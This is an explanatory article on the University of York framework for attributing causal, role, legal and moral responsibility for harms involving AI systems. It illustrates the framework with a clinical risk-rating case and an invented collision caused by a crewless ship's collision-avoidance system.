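# "Unravelling Responsibility for AI": the York framework of causal, role, legal and moral responsibility

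## What is the framework, and what problem was it written to solve?

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* examines what it means to say that someone is responsible for something an AI system did. It provides a conceptual framework for analysing the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", a graphical notation for drawing the results, and a method for applying both to particular cases. Eight researchers at the University of York, in England, wrote the paper. Five of them (Zoe Porter, Philippa Ryan, Bernard Twomey, John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli) work in computer science, two (Phillip Morgan and Joanna Al-Qaddoumi) in law, and one (Paul Noordhof) in philosophy. They released an early version as a preprint in August 2023, and the *Journal of Responsible Technology* published the final version in July 2025.

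Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to rate its patients' risk. The system wrongly rates one man as low-risk, the clinician agrees and prescribes nothing, and the man has a heart attack. His family asks who is responsible. One person might name the engineer who trained the system, because the training helped cause the wrong rating. Another might name the clinician, whose job included checking the rating, and a lawyer might name the hospital trust, which could have to pay compensation. These people need not disagree, since they are answering different questions. Porter and colleagues end their paper by noting that "who is responsible?" leaves open which of the many actors the speaker means, what they are responsible for, and in what sense.

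### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Even someone who has settled all that may struggle to find an answer, for reasons that philosophers described well before the York paper. A *responsibility gap* occurs when an AI system causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. In the classic statement of the problem, *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine can no longer predict its behaviour, so it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

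The argument depends on two conditions that people normally require for blame: that the person had some control over what happened, and that they knew, or could have foreseen, what would follow. An AI system cannot bear blame, and the people involved with it may have lacked that control or foresight.

Two features of AI make this more likely. Underspecification means that a machine-learned system reaches its outputs without a complete, explicit specification of how to do so. Engineers who train an image classifier do not write rules for recognising every object, so they are less certain than the makers of ordinary software about what it will do with an unusual image. Underspecification mostly weakens foresight. Autonomy, which means handing decision-making functions over to the system, mostly weakens control, because the system can then cause harm without any person acting at that moment.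 Language models that can use tools and pursue goals over long periods add to the difficulty.

Philosophers dispute how wide the gap is, and some doubt that it exists. In the 2024 revision of their preprint, Porter and colleagues reported one reply, that senior people such as military commanders keep enough control. On another view, the gap appears only in the minority of cases where a system behaves in ways nobody foresaw, and even then responsibility lies with whoever voluntarily took the risk of deploying it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told Sean Riley in the podcast episode *AI & Taking Responsibility*, recorded in May 2023, that the problem is older than AI. She said that people often do not know exactly what they are doing or why, and have always had to cope with that in morality and law.

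The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contributed to an outcome that it is extremely difficult to trace it fairly to any one of them. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the problem in government, where many officials contribute in different ways to a single policy. He thought that the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge officials personally, by what they caused and what they willed. Porter and colleagues regard AI as an especially bad case of this problem. Data scientists, designers, safety engineers, managers and operators may all have influenced one system, along with the companies that employ them and the regulators who approved it.

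Keeping a person "in the loop", ready to step in, is an obvious remedy for the gap, but it can put the blame on the wrong person. Porter and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the nearest operator may be blamed for failures they could barely control or understand.

"Unravelling Responsibility for AI" addresses the confusion that arises when people argue about responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands while using "responsible" in several senses at once. In 2024, Porter and colleagues described this work as a precursor to solving those problems, which they did not set out to do themselves. One of their examples is UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which says that ethical responsibility and liability for AI-based decisions should "always" be attributable to people according to their role in the system's life cycle. Porter and colleagues objected that a role is necessary for liability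 or blame but not sufficient. A system can do harm in an unexpected situation even though everyone with a role did their work properly, and someone who took "always" literally would still punish them.

### The project behind the paper

The paper is part of a research project called Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, or AR-TAS. The University of York's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021) announced £700,000 from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, for 30 months of work. The money came through the funder's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council delivered. The project's partners included the National Health Service and the self-driving car company Wayve. The university listed six investigators from computer science, philosophy and law,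 five of whom became authors of the paper.

The aim was a method for "tracing and allocating" responsibility. In the University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project*, tracing means working back as far as possible from what a system did, or what resulted, to the choices of the people who designed, built, operated or used it. Allocating is done in advance, and includes both assigning people roles across the life of the system and working out who would be liable or morally responsible if a given outcome occurred.

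Habli, who led the project, described three levels of work to Riley. At the first, conceptual level, lawyers, philosophers and engineers tried to agree on what they were talking about, which he said took up much of their time. The second level, "assurance", borrows from safety engineering the *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, for a claim such as "this system is acceptably safe". The main product of AR-TAS was to be a responsibility assurance case, which the University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes as a defensible argument that the tracing and allocation of responsibility is sufficient and complete. The third level was practical guidance for engineers and accident investigators. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* comes from the conceptual level, though its later versions move some way towards practical guidance.

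### Hart's taxonomy and what the authors changed

The four senses of responsibility in the framework come from H.L.A. Hart, the English legal philosopher. Hart illustrated the word's different senses with a story, reproduced in the Encyclopedia.com entry *Responsibility*, about a captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, because that duty came with the post. He was responsible for the loss of the ship, because he caused it. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities of a normal adult.

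Hart distinguished role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. The York list also has four members, but they are not quite the same four:

- **Causal responsibility:** the actor is a cause of the occurrence, though not necessarily the only or the main one.
- **Role-responsibility:** the actor has tasks, moral duties or legal duties that come with a role.
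- **Legal liability-responsibility:** the actor is open to criminal or civil legal sanction for a consequence.
- **Moral responsibility:** the actor is the voluntary and knowing author of the occurrence, or deserves blame for it.

Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility first, rather than second, as Hart did, because they consider it the most general of the four. They leave out capacity-responsibility, the possession of understanding, reasoning and self-control, and assume that the people in their cases have it. Their list therefore doesn't cover whether a machine has these capacities. They deal with machines separately, when they set out the kinds of actor.

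The remaining change is to moral responsibility, which "Unravelling Responsibility for AI" divides in two, following the philosopher Gary Watson. *Moral attributability* is being the author of an occurrence, so that others can reasonably ask for one's reasons. *Moral accountability* is deserving blame or some other moral sanction for it. The clinician in the example might have to explain why she accepted the system's rating, and her explanation might show that she deserves no blame. That result would be hard to state if "moral responsibility" covered both senses.

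People also call someone "a responsible person" to praise their character. "Unravelling Responsibility for AI" does not list this sense, responsibility as a virtue, separately, and discusses it only alongside role-responsibility and moral responsibility.

### Actors and occurrences

The formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" treats responsibility as a relation between an actor and an occurrence. The actor can be an AI-based system, such as a program that reads radiology images; an individual human, such as a safety engineer; or an institution, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. Porter and colleagues do not present these three kinds as exhaustive. Teams that combine people and machines, or swarms of AI systems, might later need their own categories.

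Not every actor can bear every kind of responsibility. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but "Unravelling Responsibility for AI" assumes that it cannot have legal or moral duties, be liable, or be morally responsible. The legal part of this assumption is easy to support, since no legal system recognises AI systems as persons. For the moral part, philosophers have cited AI systems' lack of sentience, consciousness or understanding, but the paper relies on the narrower claim that AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they cannot choose not to act as they do.

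The first preprint of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counted an institution as a legal person but not as a moral agent. By 2024, Porter and colleagues had accepted institutions as moral agents and saw that this raised a problem of consistency. If a company can be a moral agent over and above its members, without a mind of its own, it is not clear why an AI system cannot. They answered that a company's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of the people in it, who can choose and understand. The journal version keeps this position. It separates companies from AI systems only for readers who accept the reduction, and many philosophers think that companies are agents in their own right.

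The other end of the relation is an occurrence, which can be one of seven kinds. Most of the examples below follow the risk-rating case from the 2023 preprint.

| Kind of occurrence | Whose it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision* | AI-based system | The system rates the patient as low-risk |
| Action* | AI-based system | A driverless car changes lane |
| Omission* | AI-based system | The system fails to produce a rating |
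| Decision | Person or institution | The clinician concludes that the patient is in no immediate danger |
| Action | Person or institution | The clinician examines the patient |
| Omission | Person or institution | The clinician does not prescribe medication |
| Consequence | An outcome of any of the above, or of a physical event such as a storm | The patient has a heart attack |

The star distinguishes a machine's outputs, and its failures to produce one, from what people and institutions do. It is a reminder that a decision* may well have caused the harm, but the system that produced it cannot be held liable or blamed for it. Anyone looking for liability or blame therefore has to look to the people and institutions that built, used or regulated the system. Consequences carry no star, whoever or whatever caused them.

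The boundaries between the kinds are less clear than they look in the table. In 2023 an action* could be as little as passing a prediction on to a display, and Porter and colleagues admitted that the line between decisions* and actions* was somewhat blurred. In the journal version, actions* are only physical manoeuvres, which is why the table's example is a car.

Dividing occurrences this finely matters because the way people describe an occurrence affects whom they find responsible for it. If the occurrence is "the safety of the system", almost everyone involved has some responsibility for it and nobody stands out. Narrower descriptions make it easier to tell who is responsible for what. In an example that Porter and colleagues gave in 2024, a person may be responsible for acting on an AI radiography system's diagnosis, but not for the threshold at which the system learned to classify an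 image as high-risk.

### From strings to diagrams

The paper changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025. The first preprint was mainly an inventory of what Porter and colleagues called *responsibility strings*. Each string is a valid combination of an actor, a sense of responsibility and an occurrence, such as "an institution is causally responsible for an action", and an appendix listed more than eighty of them. Porter and colleagues did not say how to connect the strings, which matters because in any real case they form chains. For example, an engineer's choice of data leads to a system's decision*, which leads to a clinician's decision. The next steps they named were to create a visual map on which people could follow "pathways" between actors and occurrences, and to use the vocabulary in responsibility assurance cases.

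The mapping step shaped the later versions. The 2024 revision replaces the inventory with an informal graphical notation, in which arrows link actors to occurrences and occurrences to one another, and applies it to an invented collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. Porter and colleagues offered a procedure for drawing the diagram only "as a rule of thumb", and drew only its first stage, mostly causal links. Noordhof, whom they thanked for his comments, joined them as an eighth author for the journal version. That version has a general method that starts from causes and adds the other senses of responsibility one at a time, with a new diagram for each. It also gathers into a separate section the remarks on unjust attributions that the 2024 text had scattered among the four senses. These remarks cover both the overloading of operators and the evasion of responsibility by powerful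 institutions.

Michael Davis, Sven Ove Hansson, Ibo van de Poel and John Zerilli had already published taxonomies of responsibility that also drew on Hart, so Porter and colleagues claim the notation and the method as their contribution, not the four senses. The notation and method are meant to let engineers, lawyers and officials apply the distinctions together to a case. Porter and colleagues also hope the diagrams will help those who, like the technology theorist Bernd Stahl, want to study responsibility for AI as a whole network of relations. The claim is modest but testable, because it depends on whether people who draw the diagrams notice duties, causes or people at fault that they would otherwise have missed.

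## What does it take to be responsible in each of the four senses?

Each arrow in a York diagram is a claim that an actor is responsible for an occurrence in one of the four senses. The conditions for drawing an arrow depend on the sense.

### Causal responsibility

Causal responsibility requires only that the actor was a cause of the occurrence, and one occurrence can cause another in the same way. Porter and colleagues suggest deciding what counts as a cause with the *NESS condition*, which comes from Hart and fellow legal theorists Tony Honoré and Richard Wright. On this test, a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. This means it belongs to a set of conditions, all of them actually present, that together were enough to produce the effect but would not have been enough without it.

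The test is most useful where an effect had more causes than it needed. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. The victim would have died even if one assassin had held fire, so neither shot would count as a cause on a test of only whether the death would have happened anyway. Under the NESS condition, both shots are causes, because each was enough to kill the victim when combined with other conditions, such as a clear line of fire, that were not enough without it.

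Porter and colleagues concede in a footnote that the test may not be enough when two things have a common cause. Suppose only a power cut could turn off the monitor on a hospital ward, and the same power cut would silence the alarm. The alarm is then silent whenever the monitor is off, so the monitor being off can look like part of a set of conditions sufficient for the silence, although it did not cause it. In such cases it is probably better to ask whether the alarm would still have failed if the monitor had not, or whether turning the monitor back on would have restored the alarm.

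Beckers has a more formal objection, which is that the NESS condition finds too many causes. In a variation on the story, the first assassin is slightly quicker, and the victim's collapse makes the second bullet miss. Three rules describe the set-up:

- The victim dies if either bullet hits.
- The first bullet hits if the first assassin fires.
- The second bullet hits if the second assassin fires and the first bullet has not hit.

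Suppose that the first assassin does not fire, and the second kills the victim. Because the first assassin did not fire, his bullet did not hit. The absence of that hit was a necessary element of the conditions that let the second bullet hit, and the second bullet killed the victim. Every link passes the NESS test, and Wright's version of the test lets causation pass along a chain. It therefore counts the first assassin's failure to shoot as a cause of the death, which Beckers calls absurd.

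His repair, the *counterfactual NESS* condition, also compares what the actor did with what he could have done instead. If the alternative would have produced the same effect through the same chain, or through a shorter chain drawn from it, then what the actor actually did was not a cause. If the first assassin had fired, his own bullet would have killed the victim. That chain runs from his choice to whether his bullet hits to whether the victim dies, and all three steps belong to the longer chain, so his failure to shoot no longer counts as a cause.

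The objection matters for AI because accident investigations find many things that people did not do, and the York framework counts omissions as possible causes. But it does not defeat the framework, because Porter and colleagues adopt the NESS condition only "to fix ideas" and could replace it with Beckers's version without changing anything else. Wrongly counting something as a cause also does limited harm when the investigator goes on to ask about duties, control and knowledge.

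### Role-responsibility

A role can bring tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and a single activity may be all three. For instance, reducing bias in a training dataset might be an engineer's assigned task, her moral duty to the people affected, and her legal duty. An AI system can have only tasks, but these may include getting a person to act. In a 2023 example from Porter and colleagues, an automated car that asks its driver to take over has the task of getting the driver to steer.

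For the other three senses, the framework sets conditions that must hold if the attribution is to be true or just. For role-responsibility it has criteria instead, which help people judge whether the role was a reasonable one to assign:

- The role should be clear, since nobody can reliably perform a vaguely described duty.
- It should suit the context. Someone designing a system for extreme cold should not have to make it withstand extreme heat, and the effort should be in proportion to the need.
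- The actor should be able to achieve it with the abilities and support available. Porter and colleagues gave the example in 2024 of expecting a person to take control of an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, which they consider unfeasible.
- It should not conflict with the actor's other tasks or duties, as an order to deliver on time does if the engineer can obey it only by neglecting safety.

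A role that fails these criteria is still a role, so the driver with ten seconds to react still has the task of taking over. But the failure is a reason to change the task before a crash happens, and after a crash it is evidence that the driver lacked control.

The law sets legal duties, whether or not they meet the criteria. Some require only reasonable care, while others are absolute and apply regardless of effort, time or cost. Porter and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' conformity with the rules before deployment. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a maker may have a moral duty to carry out such an assessment but not this legal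 duty, and the framework can record the difference.

### Legal liability

An actor is liable when the law can punish it or make it pay compensation. Porter and colleagues describe liability mainly as it works in common law countries such as England and the United States, and leave out the public law that governs public bodies.

A crime normally has two elements. The *actus reus* is the forbidden conduct, and the *mens rea* is the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. The two must occur at the same time. A clinician who prescribed the wrong medicine to cause a fatal heart attack would satisfy both.

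For civil liability, the framework concentrates on negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused them harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. In the 2023 preprint's example, a clinician could be liable for failing to reject an AI system's incorrect recommendation if a reasonable clinician would have rejected it and the failure led to the patient's heart attack.

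The framework allows liability only for consequences, because it holds that an actual harm has to occur first. This is a simplification, since some forms of liability arise from the breach of a duty alone, as Porter and colleagues acknowledged in a 2023 footnote. Attempted murder is also a crime even if nobody gets hurt.

European liability law has changed since the York framework was published. In 2024, the York researchers cited a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that a defendant's fault led to an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The 2023 preprint also relied on the Product Liability Directive of 1985. A new directive, adopted in 2024 to replace it, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under the new directive,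 if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, a court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows is likely. The defendant can still rebut the presumption. Causation remains a requirement, but some victims of AI products will no longer have to prove it in full.

### Moral responsibility

Moral attributability has three conditions. The actor must have been a cause of the occurrence. It must have had control, meaning it could practically have chosen not to be a cause and was not, for example, under duress. It must also have had knowledge, meaning it was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues noted in 2023 that this departs from the account of Gary Watson, from whom they took the term. Watson holds that conduct is attributable to people when it expresses their values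 and character, whereas the York conditions, which derive from Aristotle, require only that they acted voluntarily.

An actor meets the control condition if they could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, even if they could not have prevented the outcome itself. Each of the two assassins had control because each could have held fire, although neither could have saved the victim. Someone who contributed to a harmful AI project therefore cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that colleagues would have gone ahead anyway.

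The knowledge condition is less well drafted. Read strictly, it excuses a manager who was ignorant of an obvious risk only because she never thought about it, even though she could easily have foreseen what would happen. Excusing her would reward inattention, and Porter and colleagues probably do not intend this. When they apply the condition, they ask what the actor would or could have foreseen, which is the better test.

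Moral accountability requires everything that attributability does, and also that the actor fell short of a moral duty or of the general standard of care and respect that people expect of one another. Porter and colleagues observed in 2024 that an organisation which wants its staff to report mistakes may do better not to blame them actively, even when they have fallen below expectations. People can also deserve praise for exceeding a standard, but the framework covers only blame.

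### How the senses depend on one another

The conditions overlap, so being responsible in one sense is often a requirement for being responsible in another.

| Being responsible in this sense | is necessary for |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Liability and moral attributability |
| Role-responsibility (legal duty) | Liability |
| Role-responsibility (moral duty) or a general moral standard | Moral accountability |
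| Moral attributability | Moral accountability |

None of these requirements is sufficient. Porter and colleagues apply the point to a 2022 document in which NHS England advised people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because of its strong association with blame and liability. They think the worry is overstated. Investigators who cannot discuss causes cannot explain how a patient came to harm, and finding that a nurse's action was a cause leaves open whether she had a choice, what she could have foreseen and whether she breached any duty. This reasoning is logically correct, but NHS England was concerned with the word's associations, and Porter and colleagues offer no evidence that people who see "causally responsible" beside a nurse's name will separate causation from blame.

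The link between causation and liability also has exceptions, and the diagram of conditions leaves out most of them. In *vicarious liability*, one party, usually an employer, is liable for another party's wrong. A hospital trust can be liable for its clinician's negligence even if the trust itself breached no duty. The trust could still be considered a cause because it employed the clinician, and the NESS condition is broad enough to allow that. In 2024, Porter and colleagues said only that vicarious liability makes the causal requirement "a little more complicated".

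An insurer can be legally responsible for a crash it did nothing to cause. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Porter and colleagues describe in their 2023 preprint, makes insurers liable for damage when an automated vehicle causes an accident. The preprint also cites *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, a 2002 case in which English judges relaxed the causation requirement for workers with an asbestos-related cancer who could not prove which employer's asbestos was to blame.

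*Strict liability* requires causation but not fault. The maker of a defective product may have to pay for the damage the product caused, however careful the maker was, and a strict criminal offence requires no *mens rea*.

In 2023, Porter and colleagues wrote that liability "almost universally" requires causation where it requires harm. That is more accurate than the journal version, which simply calls causation a necessary condition. The difference matters in practice because an investigator who ruled out everyone without a causal arrow could miss the insurer, who may be the party with the money to compensate the victim.

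### Counting the valid combinations

A combination of actor, sense and occurrence is valid if nothing in the definitions rules it out. For example, an engineer can be morally accountable for a system's decision*, but it is not valid to say that the system is liable for a patient's death. The tables in the 2023 preprint list every valid combination, or responsibility string. There are 21 causal strings, because any of the three kinds of actor can cause any of the seven kinds of occurrence. There are 42 role strings, because for each kind of occurrence AI systems can have tasks, institutions can also have legal duties, and individuals can have both of these and moral duties. There are four liability strings, because individuals and institutions can each be criminally or civilly liable, but only for consequences. There are 14 moral responsibility strings, because only individuals can be morally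 responsible, in two senses and for all seven kinds of occurrence.

The total is 81 strings. The preprint's main text gives 85 because it counts 18 moral strings, four more than the tables contain. The later versions allow institutions to have moral duties and moral responsibility, so the same rule produces more strings.

| Sense | 2023 tables | Institutions as moral agents |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | 21 | 21 |
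| Role-responsibility | 42 | 49 |
| Liability | 4 | 4 |
| Moral responsibility | 14 | 28 |
| Total | 81 | 102 |

Porter and colleagues have not published the figure of 102, which is simply what their 2023 counting rule gives for their later position.

### Why institutions but not AI systems?

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because the systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022), which they cite, similarly holds that a responsible agent is one who could have acted differently, and that only humans qualify.

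The claim is unclear, but it may mean that a system's program and inputs settle what it will do. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, rejects that as a reason for denying free will to a machine. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets out three conditions: the system acts on goals and something like beliefs, it has alternative courses of action, and its own goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. The test is whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour treats it as an agent choosing among options. The underlying mechanism does not settle the question, because humans are also made of mindless parts that follow the laws of nature. List does not claim that any current system has free will, but he considers the possibility much less far-fetched than people might expect.

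Porter and colleagues might mean instead that an AI system cannot step back from its goals and reject them. This would be a stronger position, and *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends it. That paper accepts List's three conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values, which it says requires consciousness and emotions that current AI systems lack. Porter and colleagues do not add such a condition, and without one, their claim that AI systems cannot choose otherwise assumes what List disputes. Their claim also depends on how strictly one defines control. Beckers, who wants a definition of responsibility that applies to current AI, treats any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control.

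The example of institutions makes it harder to defend excluding AI systems from moral responsibility. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so they raise similar questions about who is responsible for what they do. Porter and colleagues (2024) cited this paper and accepted that the same standard must apply to both. They responded by reducing a company's moral agency to that of its members.

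The answer is consistent, but it can leave a responsibility gap. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* summarises, argues that a group can do harm without any of its members being fully fit to be held responsible, because they may be blamelessly ignorant of the harm or under pressure to act. In the York framework's terms, these members fail the knowledge or control condition. If the company's moral agency is only the sum of theirs, the company can't be held fully responsible either, in just the sort of case where people most want to hold a company to account.

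List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, avoids this gap by arguing that some organised groups can be responsible over and above their members. Porter and colleagues say that most philosophers regard institutions as moral agents, and several of the philosophers they cite argue this too. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* lists Peter French, Kendy Hess, and List and Pettit among those who base a group's agency on its decision-making procedures and hold that its responsibility does not reduce to that of its members. Porter and colleagues adopt these philosophers' conclusion that institutions are moral agents, but not their reason for it. If they adopted the reason too, they would need another way to show that an AI system, which may also have organised procedures for reaching decisions, is not the same kind of agent.

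The legal exclusion does not depend on any of this, since the law can treat a company as a person without settling whether it has a mind. Recognising AI systems as agents would not necessarily relieve people of responsibility either. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers had designed it to be moral, or if an agreement transferred liability to someone who could bear it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that such agreements can plausibly fill a gap only if holding the group responsible is already justified on independent grounds.

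## How does the method work on a collision at sea?

Porter and colleagues demonstrate their method on an invented accident in which a crewless cargo ship hits a crewed vessel. They chose a case with both features of AI that weaken foresight and control. The ship's obstacle classifier is underspecified, and the ship is sailing autonomously when the collision happens.

### The accident

For most of the voyage, an operator steers the ship from a remote operation centre on shore. The ship can also sail itself where regulators have agreed to this. The operator sees that the ship is heading for another vessel. Before she can change its speed or course, as the international collision regulations (COLREGs) require, the link between the centre and the ship fails.

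The ship detects the failure and switches to autonomous mode. Its collision-avoidance system combines data from cameras, radar, echo-sounders and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A neural network classifies nearby obstacles, and the system should send the rest of the ship instructions for avoiding them. But it is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. Engineers trained the network to work when one source of data is poor, but these images are too degraded, and the other vessel may also be at an unusual angle or partly behind a wave. The network fails to classify the vessel in time, and the ship does not take avoiding action.

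The crew of the other vessel expect the ship to follow the collision regulations. A radio tracking system gives them the ship's position, course and speed, but no information about what the ship will do next. By the time they realise that it is not going to turn, they cannot get out of the way. Several of them die, and a large amount of fuel spills into the sea.

### Mapping the causes

The first step is to choose the occurrence to investigate. Porter and colleagues choose the fatal collision rather than the fuel spill. They then work backwards from the collision to the occurrences that caused it, and from those to the actors behind them.

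Anyone can redraw the diagram with a symbol for each actor, a rectangle for each occurrence, and arrows, each labelled with the sense of responsibility it represents. An arrow can run from an actor to an occurrence or from one occurrence to another. The numbers are only for reference and do not rank the occurrences.

| Label | Occurrence |
|---|---|
| Omission 1 | The communications provider fails to keep the link working |
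| Omission 2 | The remote operator sends no control signal |
| Omission 3 | Nobody keeps the cameras in good condition |
| Decision 1 | The ship's manufacturer decides that the collision-avoidance system is safe to install |
| Omission* 1 and those that follow | The system fails to classify the other vessel, and so fails to work out how to avoid it and to instruct the rest of the ship |
| Consequence 2 | The fatal collision |
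| Action 1 (added with the roles) | The operator follows the regulations |
| Action 2 (added with moral responsibility) | The operator raises an alarm |

Two pathways lead to the collision. On the remote-control pathway, the lost link causes the missing signal. On the autonomous pathway, the manufacturer's decision and the neglected cameras contribute to the system's failure to classify the other vessel. The paper's text is inconsistent about the last part of this pathway. It assigns the system tasks related to Omission* 1 and Omission* 2, but in one place calls the immediate cause of the collision Omission* 3.

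Porter and colleagues used the NESS condition to decide what counts as a cause. In 2024 they wrote that the missing signal was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the collision, and that the same set included the lost link, the neglected cameras and the system's failure. Strictly, these cannot all be necessary elements of one set. If no signal arrived and the system failed, the ships would have collided whatever the reasons for those two failures, so the set is sufficient without the lost link and the dirty cameras. These are more accurately described as causes of the two failures. The journal version's diagrams fit this reading, because they connect the occurrences in chains.

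Deciding what to include also takes judgement. Porter and colleagues left the rain out of their 2024 diagram, although it helped to cause the accident. They do not rank the causes they include, so the manufacturer's decision, taken long before the voyage, has the same status as the system's failure moments before the impact. The method does not provide a way to measure how much each cause contributed, but users can discuss this and whether it should affect liability or blame.

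### Adding and testing the roles

The next diagram adds what each actor was supposed to do. The collision-avoidance system has only tasks, which are to classify and avoid obstacles. Porter and colleagues assume that six other actors had legal duties to prevent the occurrences that led to the collision: the communications provider, the remote operator, the ship's owner, the ship's manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer, and the technology company that supplied the collision-avoidance system. One arrow runs between two actors and represents the contractual duties other technology companies owe to that supplier.

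To keep the diagram small, "Unravelling Responsibility for AI" also assumes that the manufacturer produced the whole ship, with nothing fitted later, and that the technology company supplied its system as a complete package. Both companies therefore count as producers of the system.

Users can then test each role for clarity, suitability, achievability and freedom from conflict. Porter and colleagues do not carry out this test in full, but their case contains possible problems. The operator's duty to avoid a collision is clear, but she cannot perform it once the link fails. The sensor manufacturer's role suits the context only if it includes designing for salt water. The duty to maintain the cameras may have conflicted with pressure to save time and money, a possibility that Porter and colleagues raised in 2024.

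Underspecification makes clarity the hardest criterion to meet. If no amount of training will enable the system to classify every obstacle, it is unclear when its engineers have made it as safe as they should. Porter and colleagues raise this question without answering it. They say their purpose is to show where such questions arise.

### Tracing liability

For liability, Porter and colleagues consider only the deaths, not claims about the cargo, the ships or the pollution. In a negligence claim, the investigator takes each legal duty from the previous diagram and asks whether the actor breached it, whether the breach caused the deaths, and whether the deaths fell within the duty's scope. The questions about breach are whether the owner had the cameras inspected and maintained, whether the manufacturer installed them correctly and explained how to look after them, whether the communications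 provider supplied a reliable service, and whether the technology company allowed for foreseeable weather.

The last question would be the hardest to pursue in court, because the claimant would have to trace the system's omissions* to something a person or company did. Dirty cameras are much easier to explain, so Porter and colleagues think a claimant may be tempted to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, even though the AI system also failed.

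Porter and colleagues then assume that a claimant has won a product liability case against the ship's manufacturer, and draw a solid arrow from the manufacturer to the collision. Dashed arrows represent the liability that other actors might face. They allow the claim to succeed either in negligence or under a product liability statute, but the solid arrow does not show which. This matters because the statute does not require fault, so success under it would be much weaker evidence that the manufacturer deserved blame.

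Several criminal offences under UK law might also apply:

- **Manslaughter:** an individual could face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, and an institution a charge of corporate manslaughter, if they grossly breached a duty of care to the victims.
- **A dangerously unsafe ship:** the owner could be liable under section 98 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995.
- **Unsafe operation:** the owner, charterer or manager could be liable under section 100 of the same Act.
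- **Breaking the collision regulations:** regulation 6 of the UK's 1996 regulations on distress signals and collision prevention could make the owner, or anyone "responsible" for the ship's conduct, criminally liable. This offence requires no guilty state of mind, but it is a defence to have taken all reasonable precautions.

The last of these offences is another exception to the rule that actors are liable only for consequences. The ship's failure to comply, which is an omission*, would be an offence even if the other vessel had escaped. An accurate diagram would need a liability arrow pointing to the omission*, but the framework does not allow one.

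### Testing moral responsibility

In the moral stage, Porter and colleagues assume the causal diagram is correct and ask which actors could have chosen differently and could have foreseen the collision.

The remote operator had no control over the missing signal because the link had failed, so that omission is not morally attributable to her. But she might still have been able to warn the other vessel. This possibility was not in the causal diagram, so Porter and colleagues add it as Action 2, with a dashed arrow from the operator to the collision, though failing to raise the alarm would be an omission in the framework's own terms. In 2024 they mentioned the alarm but concluded that, on the face of it, the operator was not morally responsible for the collision. In the journal version, they ask readers to imagine that she could have raised the alarm and breached a moral duty by not doing so.

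Whether she is responsible depends on facts missing from the case. After losing her own ship, she would have needed a way to warn the other vessel while its crew still had time to turn. Her knowledge is also uncertain. She had seen the danger, but might reasonably have expected the autonomous system to deal with it.

The result for the owner is much firmer. The owner could probably have arranged better maintenance, and Porter and colleagues think the owner would probably have foreseen that dirty cameras raised the risk of a collision in autonomous mode. This result depends a good deal on how they wrote the case, which stipulates that salt build-up was foreseeable and the maintenance poor. To hold the owner morally accountable, an investigator would still have to show that the owner fell short of a moral duty or standard, though carelessness would usually be enough.

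The manufacturer's case is less settled. Unless someone acted under duress, it could have chosen not to approve the system, and it should have known that no classifier recognises every obstacle. Porter and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that this weakness was serious enough to cause a fatal collision. But shortly afterwards they say that both the owner and the manufacturer "plausibly" meet the conditions for moral attributability, which assumes that the manufacturer could have foreseen this.

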